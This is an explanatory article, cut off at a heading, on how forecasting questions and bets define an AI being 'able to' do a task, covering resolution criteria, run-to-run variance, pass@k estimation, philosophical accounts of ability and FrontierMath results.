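# What "able to" means in AI forecasts: once, reliably or almost always

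## How questions about AI ability are asked and resolved

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that by a certain year a system will be able to do a particular task, such as translate a novel, drive across a city or win a gold medal in mathematics. "Able to" can mean that the system does the task once, that it succeeds at some stated rate, or that it almost never fails. If a system completes a task one day and fails at it the next, whether it was "able" depends on which meaning the forecaster had in mind. Anyone who bets on AI, runs a prediction market or surveys researchers has to specify the meaning, preferably before a dispute arises.

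### Forecasting questions and who answers them

Forecasting questions ask about future outcomes that somebody can check later. Most have the form "Will X happen by date Y?" or "When will X happen?" Participants reply with probabilities and gain or lose points or money depending on the outcome. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects probabilities from its users and publishes a median weighted toward recent forecasts. On prediction markets such as Manifold (play money) and Polymarket (real money), users buy and sell shares that pay out if the answer is yes, and the share price serves as the forecast.

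A headline question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and if a question's background text conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence. The person or body that applies the criteria is called the resolver. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions, though they hand the decision on a few very important ones to a named Resolution Council. On Manifold, the resolver is often the person who wrote the question. In a private bet, it is the two bettors or someone they both trust.

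Good resolution criteria leave the resolver very little to decide. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms, imagine edge cases, name a fallback in case a data source disappears, and apply the political scientist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and definitively report whether the thing happened. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that struggles with the test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal its human creators did not supply. "Will AI be able to do X?" has a similar problem whenever the AI does X on some tries and not on others, because the clairvoyant could watch every try and still not know what to answer.

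Even professionally written criteria sometimes fail, and the resolver may then annul the question, which cancels it without scoring anyone. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question is not, and resolves it as "Ambiguous" when the facts themselves are unclear. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8%. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), which asked about ordering through major AI interfaces, opened on January 10, 2025 and drew some 1,300 forecasters, who put the chance at 75%. The administrators annulled it on January 30. Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which asked about AI making forecasts on Metaculus itself, was also annulled after 185 people had forecast on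 it.

The other remedy is to let an arbiter rule. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, nobody could tell who had won. It was unclear how often "regularly" meant, and whether a test kitchen that gave its cultured meat away counted as a restaurant or as selling anything. An arbiter eventually ruled, but was not certain the ruling was correct. Gil also points out that if an arbiter's ruling is hard to foresee, forecasters end up predicting the arbiter instead of the world. "Regularly" implied a frequency but gave no number. "Able to" has the same gap, and it is harder to notice.

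### Why the same system succeeds and then fails

A modern AI system often gives different results when it repeats the same task, which people don't expect of a computer program. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a list of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely candidate, so in theory it should give the same output each time it gets the same input.

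Setting a model's temperature to zero does not make an agent's score repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. They ran twelve configurations ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Within a single configuration, the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. At temperature zero, one agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding in the arithmetic, differences in hardware and the way a server batches requests can all change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The tools an agent calls may also respond differently or at different speeds. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and because each run then built on its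 own earlier steps, they ended up with different plans for solving the task.

Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found the widest variation between runs on complicated tasks spanning several applications, where agents have more decisions to get wrong early. On one expense-reimbursement task, the models Opus and Qwen looked equal by best score, at 0.80 each, but Qwen could not reproduce that score in its other runs.

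Describing AI ability precisely requires four terms. A task is one specific problem given to the system, such as a bug to fix or a mathematics problem to solve. An attempt is one run of the system on one task. The success condition is what counts as doing the task correctly on a single attempt. For the bug, it might be passing a fixed set of automated tests. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the success condition, over a stated set of tasks and under stated conditions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, uses nearly the same terms but calls an attempt a "trial". It notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, so a single figure for a system is an average over the tasks the tester chose.

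The success condition and the success rate are easy to confuse, and a question can define one precisely and leave the other vague. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Whether that attempt should count is a dispute about the success condition, and settling it would not establish how many attempts must succeed.

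### One system, three answers

Suppose a system meets the success condition on 30% of its attempts. Is it able to do the task?

Under "once achieved", the answer is yes as soon as somebody has seen a single success. Under "reliably achieved", the system must reach a stated success rate, usually between 50% and 95%, so its 30% is too low. "Almost always achieved" here means a success rate of at least 99%, and the system is far below that. If its makers improved it to 90%, it would meet most versions of "reliably achieved" but still fail ten times as often as "almost always achieved" allows.

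Measured results show the same gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. One agent in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, a mid-sized model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the repair tasks on an average single attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once (researchers call this kind of measure pass@k) but only 15.5% all five times. People could therefore cite the same experiment to report that the agent is able to fix about half the bugs or fewer than one in six.

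### Events and abilities

Some questions seem to avoid the problem by asking about an event. "Will an AI win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad?" is settled by one gold medal, however often the winner would repeat the result. "Will an AI be able to win one?" is about what a system could do, whether or not anyone enters it, so the answer depends on how reliable the system has to be. A system that would take gold at three olympiads in ten is able to win if "able to" means once, but not if it means almost always.

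It is easy to shift between event questions and ability questions. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records a disagreement between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. They first used the terms of an existing contest, the IMO Grand Challenge, but Yudkowsky then noticed that its rules required the winning system to be public before the olympiad began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the answer no even if the technology existed. He changed his side of the bet from an event question to an ability question by restating his forecast as one about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

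The difference caused confusion for years. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the disagreement, one trader argued that the market could resolve yes if a new model did well on the previous year's problems, provided it had never seen them. Another thought the text could not be read that way. Christiano agreed with the second trader and set out his terms. The system had to exist before the olympiad and work within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours a day. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report whichever one earned gold, although a hundred companies could each make one. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on an attempt made later in the year, then "we just weren't predicting the same event."

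His rule against a hundred attempts is a rule about success rates, and it shows that forecasters need to consider success rates for event questions too. If four laboratories each enter a system with a 30% chance of gold, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one wins gold is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A forecaster should then expect the question to resolve yes, even though none of the four systems could win reliably.

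In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved yes for the mathematics contest, but its *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no. A Polymarket question on whether any AI would get gold in 2025 relied on two outside prize bodies for confirmation. Late trades listed by the market explorer Struct priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. Readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* disagreed about the result. One thought it did not yet meet the standards of the bet, while another thought it qualified because the technical capability existed.

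The medals were weaker evidence of ability than they looked. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything a system had solved. Both companies might have missed gold on a slightly harder exam, even with the same models. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect AI score at the olympiad, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That is a much stronger performance, but it is still a result on one set of six problems.

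An event question can also miss an ability that exists because nobody has demonstrated it. The creator of Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* tried to address this with a fallback. If no AI had beaten the community and no late negative result had appeared, the market would resolve to the creator's own probability that an existing AI could do it, given four months of one engineer's time. This rule accounts for undemonstrated abilities, but it requires traders to predict the creator's opinion.

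### Ways to get a question wrong

Forecasting questions can be badly specified in several ways. The most familiar is ambiguity, where a term has more than one meaning. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere mentions a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A question is underspecified when its terms are clear enough but its rules do not cover a case that comes up. Suppose a question asks whether software transcribes speech better than people do, and a study finds that it is better for business meetings but worse for most other speech. The resolver then has no rule for deciding the answer.

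A spurious resolution fits the letter of the criteria but misses their purpose. A question on whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory might resolve yes because the state rescued a carmaker that owned a self-driving research unit. Spurious resolutions can also be negative. Gil recounts a market on a North Korean missile launch that resolved no although the missile flew, because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which would not comment.

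A question can also resolve yes trivially, because of something unrelated to what the writer wanted to know. Gil's footnotes describe a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, with a counting method that subtracted deleted tweets. Somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he deleted a bunch, and he did. A side condition can also block a yes. In Manifold's *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?*, about AI operating ordinary computer programs, the creator had stressed a voice interface almost in passing. It became the main bottleneck, and the creator, who also had to resolve the market, regretted including it.

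A question that leaves out the success rate is better described as underspecified than ambiguous, even though people end up arguing over the word "able". Everyone agrees what "able" means for a system that always succeeds or never does, but the rules don't cover a system that succeeds only some of the time. The case that rules leave out is usually rare, such as a statistics office shutting down before it can publish, but systems that succeed only some of the time are common, and a question writer should expect them.

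If a question doesn't say how reliably a system must succeed and the resolver accepts one success by default, a fluke can produce a spurious yes. So can repeated attempts, since a system that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300. The ambiguity also makes the forecasts worse, even if the resolver never faces a hard decision. Metaculus warns that when two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them may get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast is less informative to the public. A published 60% might average the forecasts of people who are nearly sure the system will succeed once and people who doubt it will ever be dependable.

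Gil notes that a trusted arbiter with some discretion may serve better than a precise rule where the rule seems likely to miss the point. A writer can also put reliability into the question without choosing a percentage. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, asks whether by the end of 2026 an AI will be "able to highly reliably determine" from video whether a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, under which a player who touches a piece must move it. The system need not be perfect, but testers or the public must first have had ample opportunity to search for real games that it misjudges, so a single success is not enough. The evaluators decide how many misjudged games would defeat the claim.

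## Whether one success shows an ability

A resolver who accepts a single success assumes that a system is able to do whatever it has done. Philosophers have argued about this assumption for decades, usually with people in mind and often as part of the debate on free will. For example, they disagree about whether one lucky throw is enough to make the sentence "she can hit the bull's-eye" true.

### Ability as possibility

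The simplest answer is that "can" expresses a possibility. On this view, an agent is able to do X if the agent does X in at least one relevant possible case. A case is relevant if it matches the actual world in certain facts, which depend on the context of the conversation. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, gives the example "hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the local soil and climate allow hydrangeas to grow. The philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed influential versions of this view in the 1970s. The view is even more permissive than "once achieved", because the success only has to be possible.

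The usual form of the possibility view implies that anyone who does X is able to do X, because the actual case is one of the relevant cases. It also implies that anyone who is able to do "X or Y" is either able to do X or able to do Y. Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher, argued in the 1970s that neither principle holds for abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* sets out both objections.

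Kenny's first example is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't do it again. Kenny denies that the player has the ability to hit it. His second example is a pack of cards lying face down. If you ask me for a card that is either red or black, I can give you one, but I can't reliably give you a red card or reliably give you a black one. Suppose the possibility view is correct. Since I am able to pick a red-or-black card, there is a relevant case in which I pick one. That card is either red or black. If it is red, the view implies that I am able to pick a red card, and if it is black, that I am able to pick a black one. I have neither ability, so Kenny concludes that ability is not a kind of possibility.

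Defenders of the view can deal with the darts player by adopting a weaker logic of possibility, in which the actual case need not be among the relevant ones. That doesn't help with the cards, because the either-or principle holds even in the weakest standard logic of possibility. The philosopher Mark Brown therefore proposed that, roughly, I am able to do X if I do X in every case in some suitable set. I might pick a red or black card in every case in one such set, even if there is no such set in which I always pick red.

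Schwarz keeps the original view but argues that "can" has a weaker and a stronger reading. For example, Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, 448-961-5237. She can dial those digits, so she can open the safe in the weak sense, but not in the strong sense, because opening it by accident doesn't count. In a 2021 blog post, *Ability, control, and chance*, he describes the two intuitions that lead people to reject the possibility view. One is that an able agent succeeds reliably in a variety of circumstances, and the other is that an able agent can guarantee success without relying on favourable circumstances. He again answers that ability has two senses.

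### General and specific abilities

Separating general from specific abilities resolves some of the disagreement. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket still has the general ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a racket and ball, she also has the specific ability to serve. A general ability has to hold across many situations. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré on a typist who claims to type sixty words a minute. The typist is claiming more than that she once did it by a fluke.

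In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) expects everyone to agree that doing something once does not show a general ability. The dispute is about specific abilities, such as the ability to hit the bull's-eye on this throw. He argues that if you try to do something and succeed, you were able to do it, partly because it sounds incoherent to say that a child might hit the bull's-eye but can't hit it. His opponents reply that ability requires control, which the thrower lacks when a wild throw happens to hit.

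Whether one success seems enough to show an ability depends partly on whether you ask before or after it. Boylan (2019) observes in *Abilities and Success* that once somebody has surfed a wave, we have to concede that they were able to. Said beforehand, "I can surf that wave" is a much stronger claim, that surfing it is within my control. Nadathur (2022) points out in *Causation and the logic of ability* that the past tense is also ambiguous, since "Marja was able to swim across Lake Nokomis" can mean either that she had the ability or that she actually swam across.

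Forecasters answer a question before the event and resolvers answer it afterward, so they may read "able to" differently. "Will AI be able to prove new theorems by 2030?" is most naturally read as a question about a general ability, and no account of general ability treats one success as enough. But a resolver in 2030 who is looking at a single proof may ask whether the AI "was able to" prove a new theorem, and the obvious answer is yes.

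### Would it succeed if it tried?

Another view, the conditional analysis, goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore. On this view, an agent is able to do X if trying to do X would result in doing it. This explains why I can't pick a red card on request, since I might well pick a black one if I tried.

The standard counterexamples go in both directions. J. L. Austin imagined a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, yet she seems to have had the ability. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to make that choice, so he seems unable to take one.

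A defender can reply to Austin that the analysis covers only specific abilities, and that the golfer lacked one on that occasion. Other philosophers replace the conditional with a disposition, a lasting tendency to succeed when one tries. A good golfer is still good when a gust of wind catches the ball, just as a glass is still fragile when packed in bubble wrap. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, objects that people often exercise abilities without trying to, as when they absent-mindedly scratch their noses.

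For forecasting, the main problem with the simple conditional analysis is that one attempt is enough to prove or disprove an ability. On most theories of conditionals, if someone tried and succeeded, then "she would succeed if she tried" is true. Mandelkern uses this to show that the analysis counts a lucky bull's-eye as proof of a specific ability. The analysis also counts a missed putt as proof that the player lacked the specific ability to make it.

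### Ability as a proportion of successes

Jaster's proposal is the closest to "reliably achieved". She holds that an agent is able to do X if it does X in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do X. She calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the agent's track record, which covers only actual attempts. A track record is evidence about the modal success rate, but it is poor evidence after one attempt. The hopeless darts player who throws once and hits the bull has a perfect track record despite a low modal success rate.

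Her account deals with most of the earlier examples. The hopeless darts player succeeds in very few of the relevant situations, so he is not able to hit the bull. I pick a red card about half the time, which Jaster attributes to luck, but I can pick a card that is red or black nearly every time. One missed putt hardly changes the golfer's proportion of successes. For a patient in a coma, there are no relevant situations in which she intends to raise her arm, so there is no proportion of successes that could be high enough.

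An agent can be able to do something without being likely to do it, as Mandelkern notes. A professor in the middle of a lecture is able to take off her shoes and leave, but she is very unlikely to do so. Jaster allows for this by counting only situations in which the agent intends to act.

Jaster leaves it to context how high "sufficiently high" is, and compares "able" with "tall", which also needs a different cut-off for toddlers and basketball players. A bad driver may truthfully say she can drive if a car needs moving across an empty car park, and truthfully deny it if the car has to cross a crowded city. A darts player who hits the bullseye once in a hundred throws doesn't usually count as able to hit it, but Jaster allows that in some contexts she would.

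Quality can matter as well as frequency. Jaster offers a toy formula, m × R + n × A, where R is reliability, A is the average quality of the performances, and m and n are their weights in the given context. A forecasting question normally includes any quality requirement in its success condition, so the success rate measures only reliability.

### What it means for a model to be able

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents, so a glass's fragility doesn't count as an ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take no position on whether AI models are agents. They note that people describe what models can do in the same words they use for each other, and they adapt the conditional analysis of ability to models.

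Harding and Sharadin begin with a naive test: give the model one task and call it able if it succeeds. To show the test's flaw, they imagine a program called UNIFORM, which takes in and puts out text like a language model but ignores the input and picks every token at random, with each token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a language model has ever produced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of giving one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. If a possible success were enough, UNIFORM would be able to do anything a language model can do in text. But they think that very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, and conclude that ability requires more or less reliable success across a range of tasks.

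They add in a footnote that how reliable a model must be depends on the capability. For a harmful capability, such as writing hate speech, even one set of circumstances that leads the model to do it may be enough to worry about. This is sensible as safety policy, but even a very strict standard needs some minimum probability. Without one, it would also apply to UNIFORM, which has some chance of printing any sentence.

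How reliably a model succeeds under one set of conditions is also incomplete evidence of its ability. Harding and Sharadin distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what the agent does on a given occasion. Kevin, their imaginary expert on Ming vases, may misjudge a forgery in bad light without losing his expertise. A language model's performance similarly depends on conditions such as the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it and the method of choosing tokens. Changing these can raise the model's score considerably without changing the model itself. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is unable to do something.

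This suggests a more careful definition, on which a model is able to do X if it reliably does X under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe that most machine learning researchers use something like this definition, but they think it is still too generous, because even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised which vases are genuine, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the user asks will correctly answer "What is 23 + 34?" without doing any addition.

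Researchers have found the same thing in real models. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but much of its score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples designed so that these shortcuts would fail. GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to examine its causal reasoning.

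Harding and Sharadin's own definition is meant to exclude such cases. They count a model as able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across tasks when it "tries" to. They say a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X, without implying that the model has a will.

They suggest testing whether a model is trying by changing the input. A model that is trying to add should change its answer when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is 24 + 34?" and keep the same answer when it becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to output 57 fails the first check. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happened to say 57 the first time. A model that passes both checks but gets the sum wrong tried and failed.

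To evaluate a model this way, a tester runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as tries, and measures how often the rest succeed. The model is able to do X if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. Discarding outputs can change the result a lot. If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests and gets nine of the other ten right, it succeeds on 9% of requests but 90% of tries. Harding and Sharadin use the same reasoning to argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it try less often but leaves the ability in place. They also warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

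They acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, for instance, any change to the input may call for a different output, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Behaviour alone can also fit several explanations. The definition uses "reliably" without giving a number.

### Three hard cases

Consider three systems. One picks at random among four options and gets the right answer. Another repeats a solution it memorised in training. The third proves theorems that no human has managed to prove, and one in twenty of its attempts at each theorem produces a valid proof.

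| View | Lucky guess | Memorised answer | One success in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility (weak reading) | Able | Able | Able |
| Conditional | Able on that attempt | Able on that problem | Able only on the attempts that succeed |
| Proportion | Not able, if the threshold is above chance | Able only if new problems are not relevant | Depends on the threshold |
| Harding and Sharadin | Not able | Not able in general | Depends on what "reliably" means |

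A success rate means little until we know what chance would produce. A random guesser will get about 25% of four-option questions right and about 50% of yes-or-no questions, and 50% is already at the lower end of what "reliably achieved" usually requires. On Jaster's view, the threshold has to be well above those rates to exclude guessing. Harding and Sharadin's view excludes guessing because a random guess tends to change when only the wording of the question changes.

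Raising the threshold doesn't rule out memorisation. A system that has memorised the solution may repeat it perfectly every time, and would then meet a 99% requirement as easily as a 50% one. Testing it on a new problem, or on the old one with different numbers, would expose this. Memorisation is enough, though, if the system will never face anything new. Harding and Sharadin say that Kevin could work happily for an auctioneer who handles only vases he has seen before. He would have the ability in that job but not in general.

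The theorem prover is harder to judge because its successes are rare but not flukes. The number of darts thrown is enough to explain the hopeless darts player's one hit, but random text would practically never contain a valid proof of any length, so something about the system must explain its 5% success rate. People also readily credit others with rare feats. Schwarz notes that we naturally accept "Usain Bolt can run 100 meters in 9.58 seconds", although Bolt can't just decide to run exactly that time. In that sense the prover is able to prove new theorems, and a 5% success rate may be enough for anyone who can check its proofs and run it repeatedly. But a mathematician who needs a particular proof from a single attempt can't rely on it.

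### What question writers can take from this

The philosophers give question writers good reasons not to count flukes, but they don't specify a required success rate. Jaster leaves the threshold to context, and Harding and Sharadin let it vary with the capability, so the question writer has to choose one based on how the answer will be used.

A question writer could exclude flukes without requiring a high success rate, for example by asking whether a system will solve at least 5% of a set of problems that appeared after its training ended and that guessing would almost never solve. That would rule out both the guesser and the memoriser but still count the theorem prover as able. Requiring 90% would exclude the prover too. Its successes were never luck, so the reason for excluding it would be that the writer wants a system people can depend on.

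## Once achieved: at least one success in many attempts

Under the "once achieved" reading, a system is able to do a task if it succeeds at least once in k attempts. This definition is incomplete without a value for k. Even a poor darts player will probably hit the bull's-eye if he throws all evening. Changing k can affect whether a system counts as able as much as changing the system can.

### The chance of at least one success

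Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more or less likely. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case there is at least one success, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system with a 30% success rate has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, because the probability that it fails all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

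| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The systems in the bottom two rows look very different with one attempt, but with 100 attempts both are nearly certain to count as able. If a question lets anyone try as often as they like, k has no limit, and forecasters have to predict how many people will try as well as how good the system will be. Some question writers avoid this by capping the number of attempts, as in a 2022 bet on image generation that allowed ten images per prompt.

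### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, comes from code generation. Generating several programs makes sense there because a computer can run each one against a set of tests and discard those that fail. Sumith Kulal and colleagues used the measure in 2019 to score programs written from pseudocode. OpenAI's 2021 paper on its Codex model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the estimator that testers now commonly use.

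The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each task and count the tasks with a success, but the result is noisy. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. Then imagine drawing k of those n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The share of draws with at least one success is

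1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

For example, if three of ten attempts succeed and k is 5, there are 252 possible draws. Of these, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The tester does this for each task and averages the results.

A simpler method, which puts the observed success rate, c/n, into the earlier formula in place of p, gives 83% in this example, but its estimates are too low on average when k is above 1. For example, the true chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 75%. Two tosses give no heads a quarter of the time, one head half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. The simpler method turns these results into estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5%. The Codex estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%. Statisticians call an estimator unbiased when its average equals the true value. The Codex estimator works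 only up to k = n, so anyone who wants to know what a thousand attempts would achieve has to make that many or guess.

A system's average success rate does not determine its pass@k. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the expected pass@k as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the tasks, where p is the system's chance of success on one attempt at a given task. If a system succeeds 30% of the time on every task, its pass@10 is 97%. If it always succeeds on 30% of the tasks and never on the rest, its pass@10 is 30%, and more attempts would not raise it.

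### Thirty-two runs of FrontierMath

The most detailed public example is Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). FrontierMath is Epoch's set of original, very hard math problems. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a random guess is almost never right, whereas on a multiple-choice test every extra guess would raise pass@k.

Epoch ran GPT-5 on the same 290 problems 32 times.

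| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

GPT-5's chance of success must have varied widely between problems, and it was close to zero on more than half of them. If it had been 29% on every problem, GPT-5 would have solved practically all of them at least once in 32 runs.

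Earlier evidence suggested that pass@k rises by a constant amount each time the number of attempts doubles, which would eventually take it to 100%. Epoch found that the gains shrank, from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last, and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems chosen at random from those that no model had solved, and every attempt failed.

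Those failures make it unlikely that GPT-5 could solve many of the remaining problems one time in fifty, but they are much weaker evidence against rarer successes. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. If it made 132 attempts, as it did on each of the ten problems, there would be about an 88% chance that all of them failed, yet Epoch would still want to call the problem "within reach".

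Epoch then pooled all 127 of its FrontierMath runs, which covered models from several developers. Of the 290 problems, 165 (57%) were solved in at least one run. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5 solved only one problem in its 32 runs that no other model had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 such problems. Epoch added 7 percentage points for problems that more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might solve, and 6 for the other models, which gave a ceiling of 70%. It described this last step as guesswork.

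In October 2025, a person could truthfully say that AI was able to solve 29%, 46% or 57% of FrontierMath, depending on how many attempts and models they counted.

### Does a first success predict later ones?

Epoch argued that the 57% suggests how later models will perform. If a model can solve a problem even once, it can produce the right ideas, so a later model will probably solve that problem reliably. Epoch proposed testing this when scores rise by counting how many of the newly gained problems some model had solved before.

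The results on Tier 4, a separate set of FrontierMath's hardest problems, support the prediction. Before Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, other models had solved 13 of the 48 private problems at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 in a single run, but only 4 of the other 35. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 18 problems (38%), and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that earlier models had already solved all but one of them.

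The first model to succeed at a task may not be the one that can repeat it. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems on each of two runs, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a total of eight different problems across both runs. So it solved four problems both times and another four only once.

The opposite inference, that problems no model has solved will stay unsolved, did much worse. After the GPT-5.4 tests, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, which is 40 of the 41 private problems. At least 20 of those 40 must be problems that no model had been credited with solving as of the GPT-5.4 tests.

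Some of that gain came from fixing mistakes in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Even if all 12 had looked unsolved only because of an error, at least eight of the newly solved problems had no errors. Epoch also corrected 123 of the easier problems, the group used in the October 2025 study, for which it had assumed an error rate of at most 10%. Scores rose after the corrections, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some problems may have seemed out of reach in 2025 only because the answer key was wrong.

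Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why unsolved problems can suddenly become solvable. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If the rate per step rises to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%. A model that almost never solves a problem may therefore need only a moderate improvement to solve it regularly.

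The researchers tested small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on algebra problems in invented notations that the models could not have memorised. They trained the models only on single-step problems, then set them problems of two to five steps. Before training, the models had failed some problems on all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. Training also made some models worse at single steps they had already mastered, so even a success that a model can repeat may not carry over to its next version.

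### Setting a minimum success rate

Wang and colleagues sort problems into three groups by a model's chance of solving them. They treat a problem as out of reach if the chance is below about 2.3%. This figure comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after 128 failures and no successes, the true success rate is probably below 3/128. They treat the model as capable of solving the problem if the chance is at least 12.5%, or one in eight, which they use as the boundary between stable capability and a lucky success. Problems in between are transitional.

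They chose 12.5% because a model with that success rate averages one success in eight attempts, and eight is a common number of attempts to run in parallel. But by the formula above, such a model has only a 66% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts.

A minimum success rate prevents a single success in a thousand attempts from settling a question. But this minimum assumes eight attempts, and someone who could make 100 might reasonably set it at 1%. It would also let a random guesser pass on four-option questions, yet exclude a theorem prover that succeeds on one attempt in twenty. The minimum is better understood as a test of whether a system can be expected to succeed within the number of attempts available.

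### When one success is enough

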